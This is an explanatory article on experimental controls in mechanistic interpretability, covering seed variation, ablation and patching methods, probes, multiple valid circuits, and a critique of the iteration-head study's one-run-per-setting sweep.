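# Seed variation and multiple solutions as controls in experiments on how circuits form

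## Iterative tasks, circuits and why one training run is not enough

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained neural network runs by studying its weights and internal activity. This is difficult in large language models, since GPT-3 already had 96 layers in 2020. Many researchers therefore train much smaller networks of the same design, often with only two layers, on artificial tasks whose solution they can write down in advance. They then look for the circuit, which is the set of components and connections within the network that perform the task.

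Researchers who study how circuits form often conclude that training on a given task produces a given circuit. That conclusion covers networks nobody has trained yet, but the evidence may come from a single network. Two networks trained the same way from different random weights can give identical answers but compute them differently. How much such an experiment can show depends on its controls, namely how many networks the experimenters trained, whether they reported every solution they found, and whether they altered the networks or only looked at them.

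### Iterative tasks

A solver can handle an iterative task by keeping a running state and updating it once per input item. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) write the update as s_t = F(s_(t-1), x_t), where the same function F computes each new state s_t from only the previous state s_(t-1) and the current input x_t.

Their main example is parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The state is a single bit that starts at 0. F returns 0 if the state and the input are equal, and 1 if they differ. In the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the first input differs from the starting state, so s_1 = 1. The second input, 0, differs from the state, now 1, so s_2 = 1. The third input equals the state, so s_3 = 0. The fourth differs from it, so s_4 = 1. The final state of 1 is correct because the string contains three 1s, an odd number.

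Other tasks have the same form. In copying, F returns the current input. In composing permutations, the state is the current arrangement of a few objects, and each input is a permutation that reorders them. Sorting also has this form if the state is the sorted list so far and F inserts the next number.

### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the network design behind most current language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which in these experiments are mostly single digits. An embedding turns each token into a vector, and in many versions a second embedding adds a vector for the token's position. Each position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output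 to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head forms a query, compares it with a key from each position it can access (usually the current one and those before it), and turns the matches into weights that add to 1. It then brings in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A plot of the weights is an attention map. The MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately and can compute a function such as F from what the stream holds there. After the last layer, an unembedding converts the final vector into scores for the next token.

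This design passes no state from one input item to the next. As Cabannes and colleagues point out, a layer has no access to its own earlier outputs, so a direct step-by-step solution needs roughly one layer per step. Chain of thought avoids this limit by having the network write out each intermediate state as a token before it gives the answer. For the string above, the full training sequence is 1, 0, 1, 1, then an end-of-input marker, then the states 1, 1, 0, 1. To produce each state, the network needs only the previous state and the matching input. The "iteration head" is the attention mechanism that fetches that input.

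### One task, several algorithms

Besides updating a bit, a network can compute parity by counting the 1s and reducing the total modulo two. For the string 1011, the total is 3, which leaves remainder 1. The network can also find the parity of each half and then combine the results. The first half, 10, has parity 1 and the second, 11, has parity 0, so the whole string has parity 1. All three methods give the same answer on every string.

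The three ways of computing parity need very different numbers of layers in a transformer that has to answer without written steps. For 32 bits, the step-by-step program that *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) compiles into transformer weights takes 31 layers, while its counting program takes one. Combining halves takes five, because the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the length (Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2023, *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning and Natural Language Length Extrapolation*). Halving can also be used with chain of thought. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) treats a harder version of the problem, in which the network must also discover which bits to include, and breaks it into a tree of two-bit parities.

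Training data may not determine which of these programs a network learns. Shaw and colleagues showed this by removing from each program the rules it did not need for inputs of up to 20 bits, then testing the stripped programs on strings of 21 to 40 bits. The counting program still worked on longer strings as long as they had no more 1s than the training strings. A step-by-step program that used absolute positions failed on all longer strings, while one that used relative positions worked at every length. Ordinary transformers that they trained only on inputs and answers behaved like the stripped counting program.

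Chi and colleagues report similar evidence. Their standard transformer, trained on strings of 40 bits with equal numbers of 0s and 1s on average, scored 99.6% on new strings of that kind and 77.2% on strings of the same length in which nine bits in ten were 1s. The drop is consistent with a network that counts 1s, since such high totals were very rare in training. This behavioural evidence narrows down the algorithm but does not locate a circuit.

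Judging which algorithm is simplest also does not show which one a model has learned. Cabannes and colleagues call the iterative solution to parity the simpler one, and in the ALTA language the stripped step-by-step program needs only 7 rules, while the counting program needs 31. But the trained transformers matched the counting program, which needs the fewest layers. Counting works for parity because the order of the bits is irrelevant, so an experimenter can rule it out by choosing a task where order matters. One task in *Iteration Head* multiplies the state by the input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 11. Starting from 0, the inputs 2, 3 lead to state 4 and the inputs 3, 2 lead to state 3, so the total of the inputs does not determine the final state.

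### Runs, seeds and tests

A run is one complete training of one model. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data. Hyperparameters are the settings an experimenter chooses before training, such as the network's width and depth, the learning rate or the sequence length. The recipe is the combination of hyperparameters, task and training procedure. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

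Some tests examine the network without changing it. Researchers can inspect attention maps, or they can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some quantity, such as the parity so far, from the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not whether the network uses it, so this kind of evidence is correlational.

Other tests intervene on the network. In an ablation, the experimenter removes or overwrites a component and measures how the output changes. The replacement may be zero, an average, or the component's value on some other input. This choice can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits, according to Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) in *CircuitKIT*. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated.

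Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the network produced on a different input, to see whether the output changes to match that input. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used it on small recurrent networks, an older design that does carry an internal state, trained to report the parity so far after each bit. Suppose the network has read 1, 0, 0, whose parity is 1. The experimenter overwrites some of its units with their values after 1, 1, 0, whose parity is 0, then lets the network read 0, 1, 0. Its final answer would normally be 0, but if the overwritten units carry the parity, it becomes 1.

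They trained 30 of these networks, each with six hidden units, and all reached 100% accuracy. They then searched for the smallest set of units whose replacement changed the answer as predicted more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. Perfect accuracy evidently does not determine the circuit, but the networks may still run the same algorithm, because two units and three units may hold the same running bit in a more or less spread-out form. The count also depends on the threshold. Five language models with the GPT-2 small architecture, differing only in seed, all needed two attention heads for a sentence-completion task at a threshold of 90%, and either two or three at 95%. For one language model, the number at 95% went from two to three and back during the second half of training, so the count can also depend on the checkpoint within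 a single run.

### Three claims of different strength

The claims "this model contains circuit C", "this training recipe usually produces C" and "this task leads networks to C" need different evidence, but they are easy to conflate in a paper's abstract.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) uses the term "model instance" for a particular architecture with particular initial parameters, trained on a particular dataset. Ablation and patching inside the network can establish a claim about one instance. Further training runs add nothing to that claim, and someone who only wants to know why one deployed model fails may not need them.

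A claim about a training recipe covers every network the recipe could produce with different seeds. The evidence for it is a count of how many runs passed the same causal test for C, and this evidence is weak when there are few runs. If a recipe produces some other circuit in one run out of five, an experimenter who trains a single network will miss the alternative 80% of the time. The chance of missing it is 33% with five networks and 11% with ten. Even thirty runs that all contain C are compatible with an alternative that appears in nearly one run in ten, at the 95% confidence level.

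Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that published circuit analysis typically studies one model, often at one checkpoint, so nobody knows whether the circuit exists in models trained with other seeds. They add that anyone who studies a phenomenon across seeds is implicitly treating seed-specific details as noise. That is reasonable when runs differ only in which head performs a given function, but not when they fall into groups with different mechanisms, because an average over the groups may describe none of the networks.

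Training runs sometimes agree. Trott examined nine seeds at each of four sizes of the Pythia language models and found that heads attending to the previous token emerged around training step 1,000 in all of them, although their location in the network varied more. The study measured attention patterns, so it is evidence that what the heads attend to is consistent across runs, but it does not establish their function.

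The claim "this task leads networks to C" covers many training setups as well as many seeds. To support it, an experimenter has to vary the hyperparameters and the architecture, and should ideally have an explanation of why the task favours C that also predicts where C will not appear. On parity, for example, transformers that had to answer at once behaved as if they counted, but a network with room to write out its states could instead solve the task step by step with few layers. There is also no agreed population to sample from, and Trott notes that it remains unclear what a representative sample of language models would be. In practice, experimenters should therefore state the range of settings over which the claim has been tested.

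### Three controls

Experimenters guard against an unrepresentative run by training many networks with different seeds and hyperparameters. Changing only the seed tests whether the same training setup reliably produces the finding, while changing the hyperparameters tests how far the finding extends to other setups. A sweep with one run per setting can't show whether an odd result comes from the hyperparameters or the seed.

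The next control is to report every alternative algorithm and how often it appears. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways of sorting among networks that differed only in their initial weights. A team that trained one network would have described one of them and had no reason to suspect the other. Reporting only the best run also hides alternatives. Chi and colleagues remark that earlier work often gave the maximum score over seeds and settings, because the aim was to learn whether a model could handle longer inputs at all. They also reported averages, and on one formal language a version of their model scored 100% at best and 65.7% on average.

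Causal ablation guards against relying on a pattern that the network does not use. Attention maps and probes are both poor evidence on their own. According to *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), many different attention patterns allow near-optimal performance on strings of nested brackets, and many of those patterns have no evident interpretation. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer networks to predict closing brackets. On the harder versions of the task, a probe recovered nesting depth with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values, but deleting the directions that the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy. Masking a single attention link, from a closing bracket to its partner, lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while masking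 a random link lowered it by about one point. However, when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys instead, they found that the decodable directions do help direct attention.

Training more networks does not replace this last control. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of transformers on tasks where several rules fit the training data perfectly. They could use a network's attention patterns on familiar inputs to predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. Their ablations showed that such a pattern can suppress the rule it predicts, so successful prediction does not show that the pattern implements the rule.

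## What ablations show inside one trained model, and what they leave open

An attention map shows which positions a head attends to, but not what the head copies from them or whether any later layer uses the copied information. A head can put nearly all its weight on one token and still add a vector that makes no difference to the answer. Probes have a similar limitation. The experimenter trains them separately, so a probe may combine activations in a way that no later layer of the network does.

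Probes can succeed even on an untrained network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. A probe on the activations could still tell positive sentences from negative ones better than chance, presumably because random weights scramble the words without erasing them. The paper recommends comparing any finding with the same analysis of a randomised network. This comparison can identify findings that don't depend on training, but it can't show whether a trained network uses the information a probe detects. An experimenter has to intervene on the network to test that.

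### What a network holds and what it uses

Sharma and colleagues studied nested brackets because it is easy to calculate what a network might need to track. In ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, which they call the top of the stack. They also looked at depth, the number of open brackets (here 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0), and at the distance between two brackets in the tree formed by the nesting. Of these three, only the top of the stack determines which kind of closing bracket can come next. Their basic networks had two layers with one head each and learned from 10,000 strings with 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting.

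Their results on distance show why an ablation needs a comparison. The largest of these networks had a 64-dimensional residual stream. Deleting the two directions that best encoded distance did not reduce accuracy, while deleting two random directions reduced it by 20 percentage points on average. With eight directions, the losses were 1.5 and 49 points. Accuracy therefore depended on the stream, but hardly on the directions from which the probe read distance. The contrast is less clear at 16 directions, where deleting the probe's directions reduced accuracy by 32 points on average, with very large variation.

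A probe with perfect accuracy can still mislead about how much a model relies on the direction it finds. Sharma and colleagues trained a probe that identified the top of the stack from the residual stream with 100% accuracy, but deleting its direction did far less harm than masking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner.

A null result also applies only to the place where the experimenter intervened. Removing probe directions from the queries and keys of the second layer's head reduced attention on the correct bracket, normally about 0.98 or higher, by 0.78 to 0.89. The deletions that did no harm may have been made after the last layer, where the probes read the stream, which would be too late to affect attention.

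To find out when the matching bracket's type reaches the closing position, the researchers changed one opening bracket so that the network gave the wrong answer, then restored activations from the original string at one point at a time. Restoring the closing position before the second layer's attention recovered nothing, which means that the first layer had not already brought the bracket's type there. Restoring it after that attention recovered everything, but the researchers acknowledge that this result is uninformative because everything after that point follows from the restored state.

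When they trained the basic network with more seeds, the same routing appeared in all but one, which reached comparable accuracy with the lookup in the first layer instead of the second. They also cite four harder versions of the task as independent initialisations, but their training summary lists the same seed for all four, so those runs are better evidence about the task than about seeds.

They found a similar exception when they trained networks of the same design to make verbs agree with their subjects. In three of four seeds, masking the second layer's link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth network sent part of the information through the first layer, and its performance collapsed only when they masked the link in both layers. Someone who had trained only that network, and masked the link only in the second layer, would have concluded that the link was unnecessary.

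### What to put in a component's place

What an ablation shows depends on the value that replaces the component's output. For example, a component might write 6 into the residual stream when the parity so far is odd and 4 when it is even, and a later layer might answer "odd" whenever the number is above 5.

In zero ablation, the experimenter replaces the component's output with 0. The network then answers "even" for every string, which is correct for half of them. This shows what happens when the component writes nothing, but it does not isolate the loss of information, because zeroing also removes the constant part of the output and the later layer never received a value below 4 during training. A component that wrote 5 on every input would carry no information about the string, yet zeroing it could still break the network.

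Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average, 5. This keeps the constant part and removes whatever varies with the input, so the experimenter learns whether the network needs that variation. But this component never outputs 5 either, so the later layer's response depends on where its threshold happens to lie.

Resampling ablation replaces the component's value with its value on another input, chosen at random. The later layer gets a 4 or a 6, both values it normally receives, and the network is right half the time. The experimenter learns whether the answer depends on something that differs between the two inputs, but misses anything they share. A wrong value can also do more damage than a missing one, because it pushes the network towards a wrong answer. Each value occurs normally, but the combination may not, because the rest of the network is still processing the original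 string.

Activation patching, which He and colleagues used on their parity networks, makes the same kind of replacement, but the experimenter chooses the other input to test a prediction. If the answer changes as predicted, the component matters and the experimenter has evidence of what information it carries. The answer can still change for the wrong reason, for example because the new value activates a pathway that the network does not normally use. Experimenters can also patch more than one component at a time. Cabannes and colleagues patched the attention of the iteration head, and researchers who study permutations patch everything up to a given position (prefix patching). Experimenters can also remove a whole layer, as Gatmiry and colleagues did with the second attention layer of their sorting networks.

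Causal scrubbing tests the opposite prediction, that a change to the component will have no effect. The experimenter picks another input on which the component should have the same value if the hypothesis is right, and swaps in the value from that input. If our component carries only parity, swapping in its value from any other even string should leave the answer on an even string unchanged.

### Why necessity and sufficiency need separate tests

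Suppose a network computes parity along two paths. For an odd string, path A writes +2 and path B writes +1. For an even string, they write −2 and −1. The network adds the two numbers and outputs "odd" if the sum is positive and "even" if it is negative. The table shows the results for an odd string.

| Intervention | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | odd |
| Remove A | +1 | odd |
| Remove B | +2 | odd |
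| Remove both | 0 | none |
| Give A its value from an even string | −1 | even |
| Give B its value from an even string | +1 | odd |

Either path is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary. Removing one path at a time therefore makes both look unimportant, while keeping one path and removing the rest makes each look like a complete circuit. Patching shows that path A determines the answer whenever the two paths disagree, which neither kind of ablation reveals.

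Conversely, a component can be necessary without being sufficient. In a step-by-step solution to parity, one head might fetch the previous state and another the current bit. The new state depends on both, so neither head is sufficient alone, and removing either reduces the network to guessing.

Real networks have backup paths. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a "hydra effect" in language models, in which an ablation leaves behaviour unchanged because redundant pathways compensate. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports partial redundancy in a small language model. The model read stories containing a secret code word and later recalled the word 84.3% of the time. Zeroing any one of four heads in the first layer reduced accuracy to between 59.6% and 83.1%. The four separate losses add up to 37 points, but zeroing all four heads together lowered accuracy by 69 points. Zeroing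 four other heads in the same layer had no effect on accuracy.

Xu concludes that none of the four heads is sufficient on its own. The experiment does not test this, because removing heads one at a time measures how necessary each one is. Testing sufficiency would require keeping one head and removing the other three.

### Building a case for a circuit

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, used correlational and causal evidence to study a single network. Each input listed the connections of a random 16-node tree, then named a goal and the root, and the network had to output the path from the root to the goal. The first move depends on the whole path, so the network cannot search for the goal while writing its output. One solution is backward chaining, which starts at the goal and moves from child to parent until it reaches the root. The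 network had six layers with one attention head each, and it solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

The correlational evidence suggested how the climb might work. A probe at the position of a connection's child node could hardly identify the connection before the first layer, with an F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.11. After that layer the score was 1.00, so the first head had apparently copied the parent's identity to the child's position. Attention maps suggested that each later layer looked up the parent of the node the previous layer had found.

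Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing. If the head in layer ℓ writes the node that is ℓ − 1 steps above the goal, then its output should be interchangeable between two trees that have the same node in that place. They measured how much of the network's performance survived the swap:

recovered share = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

Each L is a loss, a measure of prediction error. The three losses are for the network with the swap, for uniform guessing, and for the intact network. The share is 1 if the swap is harmless and 0 if it leaves the network no better than guessing. It was close to 1 for paths of up to five steps, which is as far as a six-layer network can climb if its first layer only prepares the connections. On longer paths, the heads in the last two layers no longer fitted the hypothesis, and swapping their outputs made the network assign high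 probability to wrong answers.

For these longer paths, the network also climbed from other nodes in parallel and stored the partial paths at positions whose tokens it no longer needed. A probe recovered the partial paths with an F1 score of 0.93. However, Brinkmann and colleagues had used attention maps to work out which paths to expect, so the probe and the maps are not fully independent evidence. They got more independent evidence from an ablation, in which they replaced the activations at these positions with those from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four steps, almost none at five, and a large effect beyond that.

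The evidence is weaker for a further heuristic, in which the network favours children of the current node that are not dead ends. That evidence comes mainly from probes and a direct reading of the weights. The study also covers only one trained network. The network learned from shuffled lists of connections, but the analysis covers only lists that run from the leaves up to the root. The study establishes a circuit in that network but does not show how often training produces it.

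Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, tested whole circuits at the level of individual connections. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of states from a fixed number of Markov chains, which are random processes in which the current state sets the probabilities of the next one. A network could memorise these chains and identify which one produced the sequence, or it could estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. Either approach could use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs, which makes four strategies.

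To trace each strategy's circuit, they replaced the vector on one connection at a time with its average over a batch of inputs and measured how much the predictions changed, which tests whether each connection is necessary. They then ran the network with only the circuit's connections in place to test whether the circuit as a whole is sufficient. After minor alterations to the traced circuits, the restricted networks kept much of their performance. For the strategy that estimates pair frequencies afresh, the network used an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what followed them. But most of the information ran through the first MLP, which an induction head does not need, so knowing the algorithm would not have been enough to predict the circuit.

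Gibson and colleagues used patching to find out what information one part of a memorising circuit carried. The second attention layer appeared to average information about neighbouring pairs into a vector that identifies the chain. When they took this vector from a sequence generated by chain B and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from chain A, the network predicted with B's probabilities.

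This is stronger evidence than an attention map, but the restricted networks lost some performance, and the traced circuits did this well only after adjustment. Testing one connection at a time can also underestimate the importance of two connections that carry the same information, as in the table above, where removing path A or path B alone changed no answers.

### How much random controls vary

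Experimenters usually compare the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing random components of the same size. One random draw may not be typical. In the bracket networks, for example, deleting two random directions caused an average loss of 20 points, with a standard deviation of 17.

Xu found a more extreme case in the language model Pythia 1B. The test was induction, in which a model that has seen A B and later sees another A should predict B. On sequences of random tokens, the intact model was right only 4.05% of the time. Removing the 11 heads that attended most selectively to the right position reduced accuracy to zero. As a control, Xu removed 11 other heads from the same layers, and accuracy rose to 36.05%. Eight further draws of control heads averaged 8.02%, ranging from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu tested several heads that might have explained the jump, but none did.

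The spread depends on the model. In OLMo 1B, a language model of similar size, eight further draws gave between 0.75% and 1.95%, close to the intact model's 1.00%, and the original draw was typical. Xu therefore recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect and considers one enough when the effect is small. But this rule fails if the first draw happens to look unremarkable. If the first draw in Pythia 1B had come out near 4%, there would have been no reason to try another. In small networks, where an ablation takes almost no compute, experimenters may as well report the whole distribution.

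### Right answers by the wrong pathway

An intervention can produce the predicted answer through a mechanism that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. This is hard to detect because nobody knows in advance which interventions worked for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by planting extra pathways in four language models. The pathways activated only when an internal value exceeded anything the test prompts produced, so the models behaved normally on those prompts. After each intervention, they switched the planted pathways off. If the predicted answer disappeared, the intervention had worked through those pathways.

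The experiments used 1,405,500 interventions on two main tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". The risk was greatest when an optimiser chose the intervention. Distributed alignment search, for example, uses an optimiser to find the direction in a network's activations whose replacement most reliably switches the answer. In models with planted pathways that pushed individual units outside their normal range, those pathways supplied more than half of the decision in 81–100% of the search's successes on the pronoun task.

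On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far an altered activation lies from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying wrong-pathway successes, which tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen propose forcing later units back into the range they have in natural runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the decision disappears. This worked well when individual units had left their normal range, but was unreliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

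Planted pathways show that the error is possible but don't show that it is common. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on the "is" or "are" task when the researchers excluded from the search the directions most likely to carry the real information. A swap between two real inputs is therefore less suspect than a direction found by optimisation, although this range check cannot rule out unnatural combinations in either case.

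### Many circuits that pass the same test

Even if every intervention works as intended, several explanations of one network may pass the same tests. To find out how many, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their first example is a multi-layer perceptron, without attention, that computes XOR (the parity of two bits) using two hidden layers of three neurons each.

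One of their two approaches started from circuits. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit.

They started with algorithms, writing down two formulas for XOR and then searching for groups of neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate steps. XOR can be written as "a or b, but not both", for example, or as "a without b, or b without a". They tested each match with interchange interventions, which change an intermediate value in the formula and the corresponding neurons in the network, then compare the two outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

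As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates. A larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

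These counts overstate how many different mechanisms there are. The circuit test requires only sufficiency, so a circuit that passes may still pass after a harmless connection is added. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, a difference that matters less to someone who only wants to know which algorithm the network runs. But neither objection explains why two formulas both matched the same network perfectly.

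In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) offer other grounds for choosing between explanations. They argue that some properties make an explanation more likely to be true, and that researchers should prefer explanations with more of them. Simplicity is the property usually proposed, but Méloux and colleagues found that it did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is enough reason to reject an entirely different account. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which Méloux also worked on, adds a case in which two minimal explanations mirror each other exactly, so researchers cannot use simplicity to choose between them.

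That paper suggests more targeted interventions where several pathways are each sufficient. The two-path example supports this, because patching distinguishes path A from path B even though they are equally simple and both pass the sufficiency test. But richer tests do not guarantee a single answer, since the 159 matches had all passed interchange interventions. An experimenter can still list the rival algorithms in advance and choose inputs on which they predict different results. Such a test can eliminate algorithms on the list, though it provides little evidence about any others.

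Two searches of the same network can return different circuits. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched GPT-2 small for the circuit behind one sentence-completion task under thousands of combinations of published settings, including seven kinds of ablation. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections. Much of this low overlap was due to differences in size, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. The type of ablation and the choice of altered prompts together accounted for most of the variation in size. But even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed in whether the behaviour belonged mainly to the early, middle or late layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. Researchers who find different circuits in two training runs therefore need to know how much search results vary on a single run before they attribute the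 difference to training.

An ablation in one network also doesn't establish what another seed will produce. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different seeds, using training sets of 94 Markov chains drawn from the same distribution, which is close to the number at which networks switch from memorising to generalising. Some developed the induction head early, and others had not done so after 50,000 training steps. Xu retrained the code-word model with other seeds and tried the ablations across networks. A second network recalled the word 52.6% of the time. Removing its own circuit, four heads in the last two layers, reduced recall to 27.3%. Removing the same first-layer heads that had mattered in the original network had a similar effect, reducing recall to 25.1%. In the original network, removing the four heads that formed the second network's circuit had almost no effect.

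## Varying hyperparameters: how reliably the iteration head forms

After finding a circuit in one network, an experimenter can change the training settings and check whether the circuit still forms. Cabannes and colleagues did this for the iteration head, the attention mechanism that fetches the input a network needs for each step of its chain of thought. They worked out the circuit on paper, looked for it in trained networks, and then varied the width of the networks and the length of the training sequences. Their evidence that the circuit works as described in a trained network is much stronger than their evidence on how often training produces it.

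### How the circuit works

To generate the state s_t, the network needs the previous state, which is the token it has just generated, and the input token x_t, which is further back. The distance to x_t depends on the length of the input sequence, so the network first has to locate the end of that sequence.

Suppose the input has L items, at positions 1 to L. The end-of-input marker is at position L + 1 and also stands in for the starting state. The state s_(t-1) is then at position L + t, and the circuit takes four steps to produce the next one:

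1. The first attention head finds the marker and copies the marker's position, L + 1, to the current position.
2. The first MLP subtracts to get t = (L + t) − (L + 1) + 1.
3. The second attention head looks up position t and brings back x_t.
4. The second MLP computes the new state, F(s_(t-1), x_t).

For the parity string 1, 0, 1, 1, the sequence looks like this once the network has written two states:

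| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | end | 1 | 1 |
| Role | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | x_4 | marker | s_1 | s_2 |

The network is at position 7 and must output s_3. The first head finds the marker at position 5, and the first MLP computes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3. The second head fetches the bit at position 3, which is 1. The previous state is also 1, so F returns 0, and the network outputs 0 at position 8. For the next state, the first MLP computes 8 − 5 + 1 = 4.

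The subtraction is the difficult part because the network represents each position as a learned vector rather than a number. The first MLP and the second head's query and key weights have to turn the vectors for 7 and 5 into a query that matches the vector for 3, and do the same for every other combination. According to Cabannes and colleagues, this is fairly easy with wide vectors, but with narrow ones it works only if the position vectors form special geometric patterns.

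The subtraction is useful only because the training strings vary in length. If every string had four bits, the marker would always be at position 5, and the network could learn that position 7 needs the input from position 3.

### Evidence from trained networks

The standard network had two layers, one head per layer and 128-dimensional vectors. It trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) on random strings of up to 32 items. In a network trained on parity, the attention maps for 29-bit strings showed the predicted pattern. At every position after the end of the input, the first head attended to the marker, while the second head moved along the input one item at a time. The pattern hardly changed with the values of the bits, as expected if the heads select tokens by position.

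A retraining experiment showed that the second MLP computes F. The researchers trained a network to copy its input, then retrained only its second MLP on parity. The network reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 epochs, so the attention layers it had learned for copying already provided the inputs the second MLP needed for parity. In other settings, the second head's value and output weights and the unembedding also helped to compute F.

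The researchers then patched the attention. When they kept only the links in the ideal pattern and set all other attention to zero, accuracy stayed perfect. When they removed either the first head's attention to the marker or the second head's attention to x_t, performance fell almost to chance. The two links are therefore sufficient as far as attention is concerned, and each is necessary. Few studies of small transformers test both sufficiency and necessity.

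The patching leaves the MLPs in place, so it does not test the subtraction. An experimenter could test it by replacing the first head's output with its output on a string one bit longer, whose marker is at position 6. If the circuit is right, the network at position 7 should compute 7 − 6 + 1 = 2, fetch the 0 at position 2 and write 1 instead of 0. This would be stronger evidence for the circuit than a fall to chance, which many kinds of damage can cause. Cabannes and colleagues also do not report how many networks they patched, or what happened when they removed other links as a comparison.

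### Scoring the circuit across many networks

To look for the iteration head in many networks, the researchers used a score based on attention maps called "peakiness". A head's peakiness is the proportion of the states written by the network for which the head gives more than 50% of its attention to the position the circuit predicts. A head that always gives that position 51% of its attention therefore scores the same as one that always gives it 99%, while one that always gives it 49% scores zero.

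A network can also get a low score while fetching the right information. In *Clustering Head*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2024) trained one-layer transformers on the related task of adding the first five of twelve numbers and giving the remainder after division by 2 or 3. The ideal network would attend only to the first five. In many of their networks, some attention went to the other seven, but the value matrix, which determines what a head copies from each token, mapped those tokens to nearly the same vector. The stray attention therefore carried almost no information and did no harm.

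A high score, meanwhile, has the usual limits of an attention map, which shows where a network attends but not whether its output depends on that attention. Cabannes and colleagues had a causal test, patching, that would have dealt with both problems. They could have run it on every network they scored, because patching a small network takes far less computing than training it.

### One run for each setting

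The main sweep covered many combinations of width and maximum sequence length on the order-dependent task XY + 1 modulo 11, where X is the state and Y is the input. The first head almost always learned to find the marker, except when all the training sequences were very short, in which case a network may use a separate circuit for each length. The second head's score varied more, particularly in narrow networks, which also had lower accuracy. This fits the explanation that narrow networks do the subtraction poorly.

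Cabannes and colleagues ran each combination once, with a fixed seed. Even with the same seed, changing the network's width changes its initial weights, because the same stream of random numbers fills matrices of a different size. Changing the maximum length changes the training data. Each cell of the grid is effectively a new random draw, so a difference between neighbouring cells may come from the setting or from the draw.

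The researchers recognise some of this. They write that the texture of the plot indicates randomness between runs with similar settings, and in the paper's checklist they suggest that readers can infer "error bars" from it. This treats neighbouring cells as repeats of the same run. That is reasonable for broad trends, because bad luck is unlikely to explain why a whole region of narrow networks scores poorly. But it gives no success rate for any one setting, and it fails where a small change in setting has a large effect, as researchers have found in modular addition. Texture can also have causes unrelated to training. The grid for parity has a pale row near width 20, which a reader could have mistaken for an effect of width if the paper had not attributed it to a GPU failure.

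Limited compute may explain the design, since the whole study took 12,000 hours on V100 GPUs. But a coarser grid with several seeds per cell would have separated the two sources of variation without using more compute.

In the follow-up study, Odonnat and colleagues slightly varied one hyperparameter and plotted accuracy after 1,000 epochs. Accuracy jumped from run to run, but its relationship to the hyperparameter became more regular when they averaged over several runs. They attribute the jumps to timing, because a network can spend a long and unpredictable period making little progress before its weights suddenly reorganise.

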